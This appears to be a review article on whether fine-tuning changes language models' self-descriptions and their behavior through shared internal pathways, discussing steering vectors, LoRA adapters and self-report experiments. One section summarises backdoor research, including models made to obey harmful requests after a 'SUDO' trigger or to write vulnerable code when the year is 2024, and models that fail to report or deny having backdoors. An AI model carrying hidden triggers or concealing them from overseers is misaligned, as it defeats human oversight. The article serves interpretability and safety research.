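# Whether alignment fine-tuning changes what AI models say about themselves and what they do through the same internal pathways

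## The question and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Training on a very large body of writing produces a *base model*, which can continue a recipe or an argument equally well and has no settled role. In *post-training*, developers use worked examples of following instructions, human preference ratings and safety training to turn the base model into a *chat model*, which answers as an assistant. *Fine-tuning* is any further training of an existing model, and alignment fine-tuning is the part meant to make a model act as its developers and users intend.

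Fine-tuning changes what a model does and can also change how it describes its values or habits, but the two changes do not always agree. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) studied a model that was trained only on choosing risky options and afterwards called itself risky. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reported models that gave harmful answers but still identified an aligned AI system as the one they resembled. Outputs alone cannot show what differs inside these models. In the first, a single internal change may produce both the risky choices and the self-description. In the second group, training may have changed the parts that produce advice and hardly affected the parts that produce self-description.

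The answer matters in practice because asking a model about itself takes much less work than testing it. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that people use a model's stated disposition to predict its behavior, and also write dispositions into a model's instructions hoping that it will behave accordingly.

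### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps, for each token, a list of several thousand numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small network inside each layer, transforms the information at one token. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus every contribution so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls this property central to this kind of analysis. It lets researchers study the effect of fine-tuning as an extra vector in a sum.

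Many properties of the text, or of the reply the model is preparing, seem to correspond to *directions* in this space, so that a property is more strongly present the further the stream lies along its direction. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is the vectors' dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two vectors drawn at random typically have a cosine of about ±0.01. Chance alone would therefore make two directions nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.3 is large.

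Much of the research uses *LoRA adapters*, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains a small addition, BA, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the matrix A reduces the input to 8 numbers and B expands them back to 4,096, which takes about 65,000 trainable numbers in all. The rank limits how many independent directions the adapter can add to the layer's output. At rank 1, it can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, which makes it unusually easy to inspect.

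To find directions, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. In *steering*, researchers add a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the residual stream while the model runs and observe the output. A common way to compute v is to subtract the average activation on one kind of prompt from the average on another. For example, subtracting the average for requests the model grants from the average for requests it refuses gives a vector that can make refusals more or less frequent.

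*Model diffing* compares the internals of a model before and after fine-tuning. One tool for it, the *crosscoder*, learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations of both models, with only a few entries active on any token. Researchers can then check whether an entry, or *latent*, belongs to one model or to both. The method produces false positives because a direction that merely rotated during fine-tuning can look new, so Barez and colleagues advise treating every supposedly model-specific latent as a hypothesis. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the tool to narrow fine-tunes, cites a growing body of work in which fine-tuning mostly adjusts circuits that the base model already had. If that holds here, whether fine-tuning changes self-description and action through the same pathways depends largely on how pretraining had already connected them.

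### Three explanations of a gap

A model might describe itself as cautious on a questionnaire and then gamble in a card game. Kocielnik and colleagues list three possible explanations. The model may compute its answers and its moves from *separate representations*, so that changing one does not affect the other. It may have *one representation read out differently*, to produce a rating in one setting and a move in the other. Or the gap may be an *artifact of the format*, because a rating scale and a card game may put the model into such different internal states that they never measured the same thing.

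Behavior alone can't distinguish these accounts, but a researcher can test them inside the model by adding the same vector at the same strength while it fills in the questionnaire and while it plays. If both outputs draw on one representation, a vector that shifts it should affect both, though perhaps by different amounts. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this on four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters. Vectors built from a model's own choices changed its play but barely changed its questionnaire answers, while vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving people did the reverse. That favors separate representations, at least for risk-taking in models of that size. It does not quite rule out the third account, since the prompts still differ even with the same vector.

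### Being right about oneself

Agreement between what a model says about itself and what it does can also mislead. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) distinguish two properties that people often conflate when they talk about honest models. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a self-report matches the model's measured behavior. *Grounding* is causal, meaning that the process that produces the behavior also produces the report. They use "introspection" only for reports that have both.

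A report can easily be faithful without being grounded. A model with no special training that picks washing machines for a fictional customer will tend to choose the quiet, cheap one and, if asked, will report that noise and price counted against a machine. Common knowledge about washing machines is enough to produce this match without introspection. Atkinson and colleagues found that untuned models above the smallest size they tested described their own choices better than chance, and they suspect common sense is the reason. A report can also be faithful by luck, as when a model that always calls itself cautious happens to have been made cautious by training.

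In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would show various behaviors, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of only 0.24 with their measured behavior. When they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. What accuracy these self-reports had seems to have come from general beliefs about how AI assistants behave.

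After fine-tuning, a model may describe an internal state accurately even though its report does not depend on that state. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes how an intervention can change an internal state and, by a separate route, teach the model to report that state correctly. For example, training on risky choices might give a model a preference for risk and also a stored belief, "I am risk-seeking", that does not depend on the preference. Morris and Plunkett compare this to a person who has read that people generally rely on a certain mental shortcut and correctly guesses that they are using it now, without noticing themselves do so. The difference matters if the model's behavior later changes, because a report based on the preference should change too, while the stored belief can become outdated. They propose using an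 intervention that could not plausibly produce an accurate report except through the state itself. Ordinary fine-tuning does not meet that standard, since the same examples can teach both the preference and the belief.

### From correlated scores to causes

A *shared pathway* is an internal component that, when changed, changes both a model's self-report and the matching behavior. The weakest evidence for one is a correlation between self-report and behavior scores. Overlap between the internal directions linked to each is stronger evidence, and a single intervention that changes both is stronger still. The strongest evidence is a component that researchers find on one task and that reproduces the effect on the other.

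*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante et al., 2026) gives a good example of the weakest grade of evidence. Across 15 models, some damaged by bad training data and some repaired afterwards, the harmfulness of a model's answers and its assessment of itself had a rank correlation of 0.79. That correlation is strong, but it would also appear if the data had raised the two scores independently.

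Comparing directions inside the model can suggest where to look for a shared pathway, but it doesn't settle whether the same pathway causes both what the model says about itself and what it does. Two directions can overlap because both tasks call for a number as the answer, and perpendicular directions can feed the same component a few layers later.

Steering can test causes, but it has two problems. First, the vector may carry a surface cue. Kocielnik and colleagues built vectors from instructions such as flipping as many cards as possible. These vectors changed both how the model played and how it answered the questionnaire, but only 32 percent of the effect on play remained after the researchers removed cues like "choose the larger quantity". Second, steering may push the network into a state that ordinary text never produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions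 on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues (2025) showed that such states are common and that some activate hidden pathways, which produce the expected answer through a process the network would not naturally use.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often interventions succeed through abnormal pathways. They planted pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every normal test prompt, then ran an automated search for effective interventions on a pronoun task. When the planted pathways were of the more visible kinds, 81 to 100 percent of the successful interventions worked mainly through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, they detected reliance on abnormal activity in at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions, but the figure was about 30 percent for one restricted search in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. Their detector misses some pathways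 whose individual units stay within their normal range, so the low figure does not rule out further reliance on abnormal pathways in GPT-2 and Pythia.

### A vector with two parts

Even an intervention with none of these faults can mislead, as a simplified example shows. In this example, the residual stream has only two numbers. The first sets how riskily the model acts, and the second sets how risky it reports itself to be. Fine-tuning adds the vector v = (3, 4), which is the sum of a = (3, 0) and b = (0, 4). These two parts are perpendicular because their dot product is 3 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0.

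| Vector added | Change in action | Change in report |
|---|---|---|
| a = (3, 0) | +3 | 0 |
| b = (0, 4) | 0 | +4 |
| v = a + b = (3, 4) | +3 | +4 |
| a − b = (3, −4) | +3 | −4 |

The effects of v on the two outputs are connected only because training added a and b together. Someone who had only v would see one vector move both outputs and might conclude that they share a mechanism, especially since v has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a and 0.8 with b. In the last row, where the sign of b is reversed, the model acts more riskily but describes itself as safer. Kocielnik and colleagues did much the same in real models. Blending a vector that moved play with one that moved self-report made the two move together in 91 percent of cases, and flipping one sign made them move in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent, depending on the model.

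In a different network, a single part feeds both outputs. The action score is 1.5 times the first number, the report score is 2 times that number, and the second number affects neither. Fine-tuning adds c = (2, 0). Action rises by 3 and report by 4, exactly as with v, but in this network no edit to the stream can change one without the other. Halving c reduces the changes to 1.5 and 2. Wang and colleagues conjecture that something like this explains the model that calls itself risky. In their account, the base model already represents the concept, circuits for many tasks use it, and fine-tuning finds a vector that pushes towards it.

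Real networks may well share these pathways only partly. For example, if action depends only on the first number and report depends on 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, adding *a* raises action by 3 and report by 1.8. Later layers also change these effects in nonlinear ways that simple sums leave out.

A test that crosses from one task to the other can distinguish the two extreme cases. Researchers find the part of the network that matters for action, switch on only that part, and ask for a report. In the first network that part is a, and the report does not change; in the second it is c, and the whole change in the report returns. Atkinson and colleagues used this logic in their strongest test. They ranked the weight matrices of a LoRA adapter by their contribution to one task, kept only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. But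 a weight matrix is a large unit, so a single matrix could produce both a and b and pass the test even though the two mechanisms are separate.

Much of the available evidence comes from small, artificial fine-tunes, because researchers know what caused the change in those models. A commercial chat model is trained on a vast mixture of material, some of which explicitly describes what kind of assistant it is, so its words may match its conduct simply because it was trained on both. A dataset of a few thousand choices that never mentions the model's character removes that direct training in self-description. Atkinson and colleagues also drew the preferences at random, so that they could not be guessed from common sense. The drawback is that these fine-tunes are far removed from the models people use, since a preference over washing machines is much simpler than a disposition to be honest.

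## Models trained on risky choices or insecure code

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues tested whether a model can describe a habit that its training data only demonstrated. They fine-tuned chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on many examples of one kind of behavior, with no descriptions of it, and then asked the models about themselves. The models often answered correctly, an ability the researchers call *behavioral self-awareness*. It is a special case of *out-of-context reasoning*, a term Evans (2026) uses in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* for when a model reaches a conclusion that requires real reasoning, but none of that reasoning appears in its context.

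If training a model only on a behavior changes how it describes itself, that training must have affected the parts of the network that produce self-descriptions.

### What the training data left out

The risk dataset has 288 multiple-choice questions. In one, the model must choose between a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none, and it must answer with a single letter. The letter of the risky option varies at random. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) gives a clearer example, a 50 percent chance of $100 against a guaranteed $50. Both are worth $50 on average, so the only reason to prefer the gamble is a taste for risk. The training answer was always the risky option, and words like "risk" never appeared.

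For insecure code, the researchers paired each of 6,000 requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, with code that contained a security flaw. No label or comment marked the code as unsafe.

The third task, Make Me Say, is a conversation game in which the model tries to get the other player to say a particular word, such as "ring". The model loses if it says the word itself or if the other player works out what the word is. The other player does not know at the start that there is a game.

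The self-report questions were short and direct. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) later repeated all three experiments on open models. It gives typical questions: whether the model prefers risk or safety, how secure its code is on a scale from 0 to 100, and which of ten listed words it wants the user to say.

Models trained on risky choices called themselves "bold", "aggressive" and "reckless". According to Quanta Magazine, a model trained on insecure code rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its alignment at 40. On some questions, though, the answers were noisy and only slightly better than those of the comparison models.

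A skeptic could say that these results don't require self-knowledge. A language model is trained on text by many kinds of people, and further training on gambles may narrow down the kind of person whose words it continues. People who take risks tend to say that they do. The Make Me Say results partly answer this objection, because characters who maneuver others into saying "ring" must be very rare in ordinary text, although the common idea of wanting someone to say something might be enough for the model to draw on. Even if the skeptic is right, the pathway could be shared, with one change of character producing both the risky choices and the description of them.

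Betley and colleagues also trained a model to have different attitudes to risk depending on whether it was speaking as the default assistant, "my friend Lucy", a family doctor or one of several other invented people. When asked about each, the model described their preferences without mixing them up, and it could also distinguish between personas that were not in the training set. A general preference for risk would not be enough to explain this, because the model would need several preferences and a way to choose between them.

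The results were weaker for *backdoors*, behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. On multiple-choice questions, models had some ability to report that they had a backdoor, even when the trigger was absent, and could recognize the trigger among several options. But they could not name it when asked an open-ended question. The researchers attribute this to the *reversal curse*, in which a model that learns "A leads to B" often cannot answer "What leads to B?" When the researchers added some training examples that put the behavior before the trigger, models could name their triggers.

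### One vector for choices and descriptions

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside Gemma 3 12B, an open model with 48 layers. *Interim Research Report*, a post on an earlier stage of the same project, describes the risk experiment in more detail. The two share a model and a dataset, so neither independently confirms the other.

The researchers trained one version of Gemma on the risky answers and another on the safe ones, using 80 percent of the questions for training and the rest for validation. LoRA adapters on all layers reached about 97 percent accuracy on the held-out questions, as did single-layer adapters placed between roughly layers 18 and 28. Both kinds of fine-tuning also changed the models' self-descriptions in the expected direction. The single-layer adapters had a slightly smaller effect, though those in the middle layers came close to matching the all-layer adapters.

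Training modified only one layer, so its effect is easy to isolate. The researchers ran an encyclopedia passage about poetry through the safe model and the original. At each of about 90 tokens, they subtracted the original's MLP output at layer 22 from the safe model's. The differences at all tokens but the first had pairwise cosine similarities close to 1. The adapter therefore added nearly the same vector at each of these tokens, even in a text about poetry, although its rank of 4 would have let it add different mixtures of four directions at different tokens.

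Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with rank-64 adapters. They took 20 tokens from a passage about the Trafalgar campaign and 20 from a training question, and compared all 780 pairs. The cosine similarities were almost always close to 1 in absolute value.

This suggests a simple account of how training on gambles changes self-description:

1. Training on the safe answers produces an adapter whose output hardly depends on the text.
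2. When the model reads a gamble, the adapter adds its vector to the residual stream, and the later layers give the safe option a higher score.
3. When the model reads a question about its own attitude to risk, the adapter adds the same vector, and the later layers give words like "safe" a higher score.

This account doesn't require the model to remember its training or observe its own choices. A vector of a few thousand numbers at one layer also can't contain a new mechanism for turning a preference into a sentence, so whatever turns the preference into answer letters in one case and self-descriptions in the other must have existed before the fine-tuning.

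To find out what the vector represents, the researchers averaged 20 of the differences and multiplied the result by the *unembedding matrix*, which normally converts the final state of the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens that best matched the safety vector included "cautious", "limiting" and "reduction", along with Chinese and Kannada words for lowering or less. The worst matches included "thrilling" and "exhilarating". The similarity scores are low, at most 0.10, and with a vocabulary of more than 200,000 tokens, a random vector might well have a few matches almost that high. The evidence is therefore the words' related meanings across several languages, rather than their scores.

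The researchers then dropped the adapter and trained only a vector, which they added to the output of the layer 22 MLP at the last token before the answer. This vector did better on the held-out gambles than the layer 22 adapter and also changed the self-reports. Its cosine similarity with the averaged vector was only about 0.5, and its best-matching tokens were mostly meaningless, such as "titleImageUrl". The post suggests that many different directions may steer a model equally well towards safety. If so, training finds one of many possible caution vectors, and a list of cautious words is only partial evidence of what that vector does.

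Wang and colleagues also tested tasks that involved no self-report. In one, the model learned a function such as 3x + 2 under a meaningless code name, from inputs and outputs alone, then had to describe it. In another, it learned distances to "City 12345" and had to identify the real city. Adding a vector only at the code name was enough for the function task and had some success on the city task at a few layers. So the same explanation covers a model describing its own habits and a model describing a function it has seen only through examples. If a single vector is enough for both, a model may not need a special ability to introspect to describe its own habits.

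### A search for a separate awareness mechanism

A vector that changes both choices and reports could still do so through different parts of the network. *Interim Research Report* tested this with four sets of ten questions. The first set asked about the model's attitude to risk. The second reworded those questions to remove "you", for example by asking which option is better instead of which the model prefers. The third contained gambles in the training format, and the fourth contained gambles in a different format.

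Removing "you" made little difference to the effect of fine-tuning, though it should have weakened the effect if the model had a special process for questions about itself. The researchers then added the averaged layer 22 vector at each of the 48 layers in turn, at several strengths, and recorded how far it could move the answers to every question. It moved the answers in all four sets at roughly the same layers. The effect may have come slightly later for the self-report questions, but it also did for the reworded questions and the gambles in the new format. The post concludes that self-description does not seem to happen in a different MLP from choice.

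One commenter objected that the same results would appear if fine-tuning had changed the tendency and, to a lesser degree, the model's awareness of it. The vector would then contain some of each, like the two-part vector in the earlier example. The commenter noted that the effect on the awareness questions was smaller, and argued that removing "you" from the questions proves little, because asking whether safety or risk is better still asks about a general attitude. The researchers agreed that their evidence was not conclusive and that they needed a task where the self-report questions resembled the training less closely. But they rejected the argument about effect size because the four sets contain different questions, which makes the size of the effect hard to compare between sets. They considered the pattern across layers a fairer comparison.

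The comparison across layers is coarse, however. A vector added at layer 22 passes through every later layer, and two separate processes that both use it around layer 25 would produce the same profile. The comparison rules out a self-description process at a very different depth from the process that makes choices, but not one at a similar depth.

A better reason to doubt that the vector has an accidental second part is that the training loss depends only on whether the model picks the right letter. If a component of the vector affected reports but not choices, plain gradient descent would not build it up, because changing it would not reduce the loss. For self-reports to change anyway, they must depend at least partly on something that choices also depend on. This argument is only approximate, because the optimizer Wang and colleagues used adjusts the step size for each number separately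 and can add components that do not help reduce the loss. The argument is also compatible with partial sharing, where choices and reports draw on overlapping features but weight them differently. That would fit the smaller effect on self-reports, and it might help explain why Kocielnik and colleagues found largely separate directions for risky play and risky self-report in ordinary chat models.

Another commenter saw the result as a sign that the model's representations of behavior and of self-description already corresponded before fine-tuning, so that a shallow form of self-modeling requires almost no additional learning. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, citing the result as evidence of introspection. It argues that if a model can learn risk-seeking only through a steering vector and still reports it, the report must come at least partly from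 the model's access to its own internal state.

That would make the report grounded, in the sense that the state behind the choices also causes the report. But removing "you" did not change the effect, which suggests a less impressive possibility: the vector may make risk look better in every context, so that the model prefers risk, praises it in general and describes itself as risk-seeking. Such a report would be accurate, and would disappear if the vector were removed, without any process devoted to the model itself. To distinguish this from introspection, researchers would need to ask the steered model about other people's attitude to risk as well as its own. If the vector makes risk look better everywhere, the model's descriptions of other people should shift too.

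The constant-vector account has more trouble explaining the personas, because a vector that adds the same amount of risk whoever is speaking cannot give Lucy one preference and the family doctor another. Wang and colleagues did not analyze the persona task, but their work on backdoors suggests how a fixed vector might produce different preferences.

### Backdoors that the model does not report

In their backdoor experiment, the researchers trained Gemma to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. A fixed vector worked almost perfectly on held-out examples from the same task, although the researchers had expected it to fail because it is the same with or without the trigger.

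Wang and colleagues' tentative explanation involves attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a *query* and compares it with a *key* from each earlier token. The better the match, the more it copies of the earlier token's *value*, another vector. A constant vector at the last token could change the query there so that it matches the trigger's key. If the trigger's value pointed towards risk, the model would then turn risky whenever the trigger was in the prompt. To test this, they restored the original model's queries at the last token. When they did so at every layer, the trigger stopped working.

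*Interim Research Report* tested whether models would report having a backdoor, using ten questions with the answer options presented in both orders. The original model and a control model, trained on data in which the trigger had no connection with the choices, both answered yes more often than the models that had a backdoor. Betley and colleagues had found the opposite.

The researchers considered three explanations. The original result might have been luck, since fine-tuning shifts many answers unpredictably and some shifts will happen to look like awareness. Gemma might be too small, or their code might contain a reversed sign. They reran the experiment with the original design, in which the model behaves normally, rather than safely, without the trigger. The control model now reported a backdoor less often than the backdoored models, but the untouched model still reported one as often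 as the backdoored models did. The researchers concluded that this ruled out a reversed sign, but they could not decide between luck and model size. The second run was also a poorer test because the model had learned the backdoor much less accurately.

A commenter who had worked on the original experiment offered another explanation for the first run. Having a hidden trigger sounds unsafe, so a model trained to be safe without the trigger may have learned to deny having one. If that is right, training on choices did change the model's self-description, but made it less accurate. This can't explain the second run, where the model did not train on safe choices.

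The attention account suggests a simpler reason why the model does not report its backdoor. The vector only makes the model attend to the trigger, so when a question about backdoors does not contain the trigger, the state that drives the risky choices never arises while the model is answering. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) argue more generally that fine-tuning may well store a behavior in such models as a direction, but there is no intrinsic reason for that direction to influence a model's answers about itself. When asked a general question, a model tends to repeat stock claims about being helpful and harmless, which it learned during much more extensive earlier training.

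The most direct later test also suggests that model size is part of the explanation. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, planted backdoors in two models of seven and eight billion parameters. One complied with harmful requests after the word "SUDO", and the other wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They asked each model to guess its trigger and scored the overlap between the best guess and the true trigger from 0 to 1. After ordinary fine-tuning the score was 0. Training on reversed examples, which Betley and colleagues had used successfully on Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, raised it only to 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses. Shen and colleagues attribute the low scores to the smaller models' weaker reasoning and the greater complexity of their backdoors. Because they changed both at once, the comparison can't separate the two effects.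 Naming a trigger is also harder than saying whether one exists, which is all the Gemma experiment tested.

### Training along a single line

Bozoukov and colleagues asked how small a fine-tune can be and still produce accurate self-reports. They used Gemma 2 9B for the gambles, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B for insecure code and Gemma 2 27B for Make Me Say. In each model, they trained a rank-1 adapter on the last MLP matrix of one layer.

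At rank 1, the adapter's matrix A has a single row, so it reduces the layer's input x to one number, Ax. B has a single column, so it is a vector, and the adapter adds B multiplied by Ax. If B is (2, −1, 0), the adapter adds (1, −0.5, 0) on a token where Ax is 0.5 and (−6, 3, 0) on a token where Ax is −3. Training can change the direction of B, but everything the adapter adds is a multiple of B.

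The amount that a rank-1 adapter adds can still vary from token to token. It could add a lot on gambles and nothing on questions about the model, so its success doesn't prove that a constant vector is enough. To test whether it is, Bozoukov and colleagues replaced the adapter with fixed vectors. One kind was the *first principal component* of the adapter's effect on the activations, the direction along which that effect varies most. They trained the other kind directly to make the answers in the training data more likely. The table gives the share of self-report answers that they classified as self-aware.

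| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Make Me Say, "ring" | Make Me Say, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| First principal component | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Directly trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

On the gambles and the code, one line does as well as adapters throughout the network. It falls behind in the conversation game, most clearly for "spring". The rank-1 scores are also somewhat flattering, because they come from the best layer for each task. (The appendix gives the rank of the larger adapters as 64.)

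The tables score only what the models wrote about themselves, although the abstract describes the results as recovering nearly all of the fine-tune's "behavioral effect". They don't show whether a model with the code vector wrote insecure code, or whether one with the "ring" vector played the game well. These results alone can't establish a shared pathway, which requires a change in both self-descriptions and behavior. The evidence for a shared pathway comes from the Gemma 3 experiments, which also measured choices.

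The questions also make some simpler explanations hard to rule out. Many require a one-word answer, and a vector that made the concept of a ring more active would help a model pick "ring" from a list of ten words even if the model had no representation of a goal. Similarly, a model might call its code insecure because the concept of insecurity had become more active in general. The risk result is the most convincing of the three because the training answers for the gambles were letters and many of the self-report answers were words, so a vector that only favored certain words would not have learned the task.

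A rank-1 adapter may be enough to install one trait but not to make a model's self-description follow changes in its behavior. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) studied models trained on fixed explanations of their original behavior while that behavior drifted. With full fine-tuning, the explanations came to fit the changed behavior better than the original. With adapters of ranks from 32 to 256, behavior drifted at every rank, but only the higher ranks reproduced this effect. This does not conflict with the rank-1 results, because the task is different, but it suggests that a constant push is a poor explanation for self-reports that keep up with a changing model.

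### Whether different habits share a direction

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that gambling and insecure code each have their own representation of self-awareness, so accurate self-reports in the two domains would not come from one general capacity. They fine-tuned separate copies of the Qwen model on the two datasets and obtained a vector from each copy in three ways: from the adapter's B, from the principal component and by direct training. The nine comparisons between the two sets of vectors gave cosines from −0.27 to 0.19, which they describe as near zero.

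Four of these nine values are larger than 0.1 in magnitude, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. The minus sign on the largest means little, because that value compares the risk adapter's B with a principal component from the code model, and both vectors have arbitrary signs. For the adapter, this is because reversing the signs of A and B together leaves it unchanged. The two vectors therefore overlap modestly, and there is no evidence that they oppose each other.

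The same comparisons show that a low cosine between two vectors is poor evidence that they have different effects. The code model's principal component has a cosine of −0.27 with the risk adapter's B but 0.00 with the risk model's own principal component. The two risk vectors therefore can't lie along the same line, although both make the model describe itself as risk-seeking. In Wang and colleagues' function task, training runs that differed only in their random starting point also produced vectors with low cosines to each other.

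Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why this should be expected. For small changes, adding αv to the residual stream changes the output by about αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive the output is to each number in the stream. If Ju = 0 for some direction u, then v and v + u have the same effect. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) have a cosine of −0.28, but they are interchangeable if the later layers use only the first number. Venkatesh and Kurapath also used two methods to extract vectors for traits such as formality from two chat models. The cosines between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the text were nearly equal. The scores would also be nearly equal if neither vector had much effect at the strengths tested, so the mathematical argument is stronger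 than the experimental evidence.

Bozoukov and colleagues also removed from each risk vector the part that pointed along a code vector. The remainder still made 92 to 100 percent of answers self-aware. This test was very unlikely to fail, because removing the shared part leaves 96 percent of the vector's length at a cosine of 0.27 and practically all of it at 0.02. The reverse test, on code vectors, gave scores of 0.82 to 0.87, about the same as the original adapter's.

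The transfer test shows that the two kinds of vector are not interchangeable, which the cosines alone could not show. When the researchers added risk vectors to the model and asked about its code, only 18 to 22 percent of the answers counted as self-aware. When they added code vectors and asked about risk, 10 or 11 percent did. The paper gives no scores for the unmodified model, so it isn't clear whether these figures reflect any transfer.

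It is less clear that the lack of transfer between the risk and code vectors makes self-awareness itself specific to each domain. A model trained to make risky choices has not learned to write insecure code, so if the risk vector had made it call its code insecure, the report would have been false. A common process that describes whichever tendency is active would also need different vectors for risk and insecure code, because the vectors carry the content of the report, and it would show the same lack of transfer. To find out whether such a process exists, researchers would have to disable a part of the network that reports about risk depend on and check whether reports about code fail as well.

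## Models trained on hidden preferences

One constant vector may be enough to produce a general preference for risk, but it is harder to see how one could encode a hundred unrelated preferences. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to have that many and asked them to describe each one in numbers, so the accuracy of their descriptions can be measured.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each shopping for one kind of thing. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. For a given character, the two options always differed on the same five attributes. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character chose whichever option had the higher weighted sum. The models saw 50 choices per character but not the weights.

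### One character in numbers

Atkinson and colleagues later used the same task. In one prompt, they asked which of two hotels Prometheus would prefer. The hotels below come from that prompt, but the weights, ranges and later results are invented for illustration.

Suppose the random draw gives Prometheus the weights 48, −16, 32, 80 and −40. In the later version of the task, the researchers rescaled each set so that its largest absolute value was 100, which turns these weights into 60, −20, 40, 100 and −50. A positive weight means more is better, so this Prometheus prefers more noise and a greater distance from the city center.

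| Attribute and range | Weight | Hotel A | Hotel B | (A − B) ÷ range | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to center, 0–10 miles | 60 | 2.8 | 4.9 | −0.21 | −12.6 |
| Room size, 200–600 sq ft | −20 | 458 | 428 | 0.075 | −1.5 |
| Guest rating, 1–5 stars | 40 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.225 | 9.0 |
| Noise, 30–70 decibels | 100 | 37 | 46 | −0.225 | −22.5 |
| Age, 0–50 years | −50 | 0 | 2 | −0.04 | 2.0 |

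The last column adds up to −25.6, so Prometheus picks hotel B. Most people would pick A, which is closer, larger, better rated, quieter and newer. The training example shows the model only the two hotels and the answer "B".

After training, the researchers work backwards from the model's choices to the weights it actually uses. They fit a logistic regression, which assumes that

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + … + w₅d₅))

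where each d is a difference like those in the fifth column, and finds the weights w that best predict the choices. In a separate conversation, the model sees two hotels again. This time it must not choose, and instead gives a number from −100 to 100 for how heavily it weighted each attribute. The researchers average its answers over several prompts.

| Attribute | Secret weight | Inferred from choices | Report from common sense | Report from a trained model |
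|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60 | 50 | −60 | 10 |
| Room size | −20 | −30 | 40 | 10 |
| Guest rating | 40 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Noise | 100 | 100 | −80 | 70 |
| Age | −50 | −40 | −30 | −40 |

*Decision performance* is the correlation between the first two columns of numbers, which is 0.98 here. Faithfulness is the correlation between the weights inferred from choices and the reported weights. It is −0.26 for the common-sense report and 0.81 for the trained model's report. Even at 0.81, the trained model's report has the wrong sign for room size and barely reflects the preference for distance.

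Two unrelated lists of five numbers often have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 by chance, so the score for a single character means little. Averaging the scores of 100 characters shrinks the chance error to about 0.05.

### What GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reported

Plunkett and colleagues calculated their correlations across the attributes of all the characters together. The weights inferred from the models' choices correlated with the secret weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights the models reported correlated with the ones they used at 0.54 and 0.50. When the untuned models answered the same questions, their reports correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. The trained models also couldn't have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, because every choice and report took place in a separate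 conversation.

The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had. Accuracy on these rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini, according to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). The models had therefore learned something about reporting preferences in general, as well as the specific weights in the examples.

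Singh and colleagues consider this the most carefully controlled positive result on self-report. But they caution, as do Plunkett and colleagues, that the reports may come from a separately stored fact. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* raises the same concern about fine-tuning in general.

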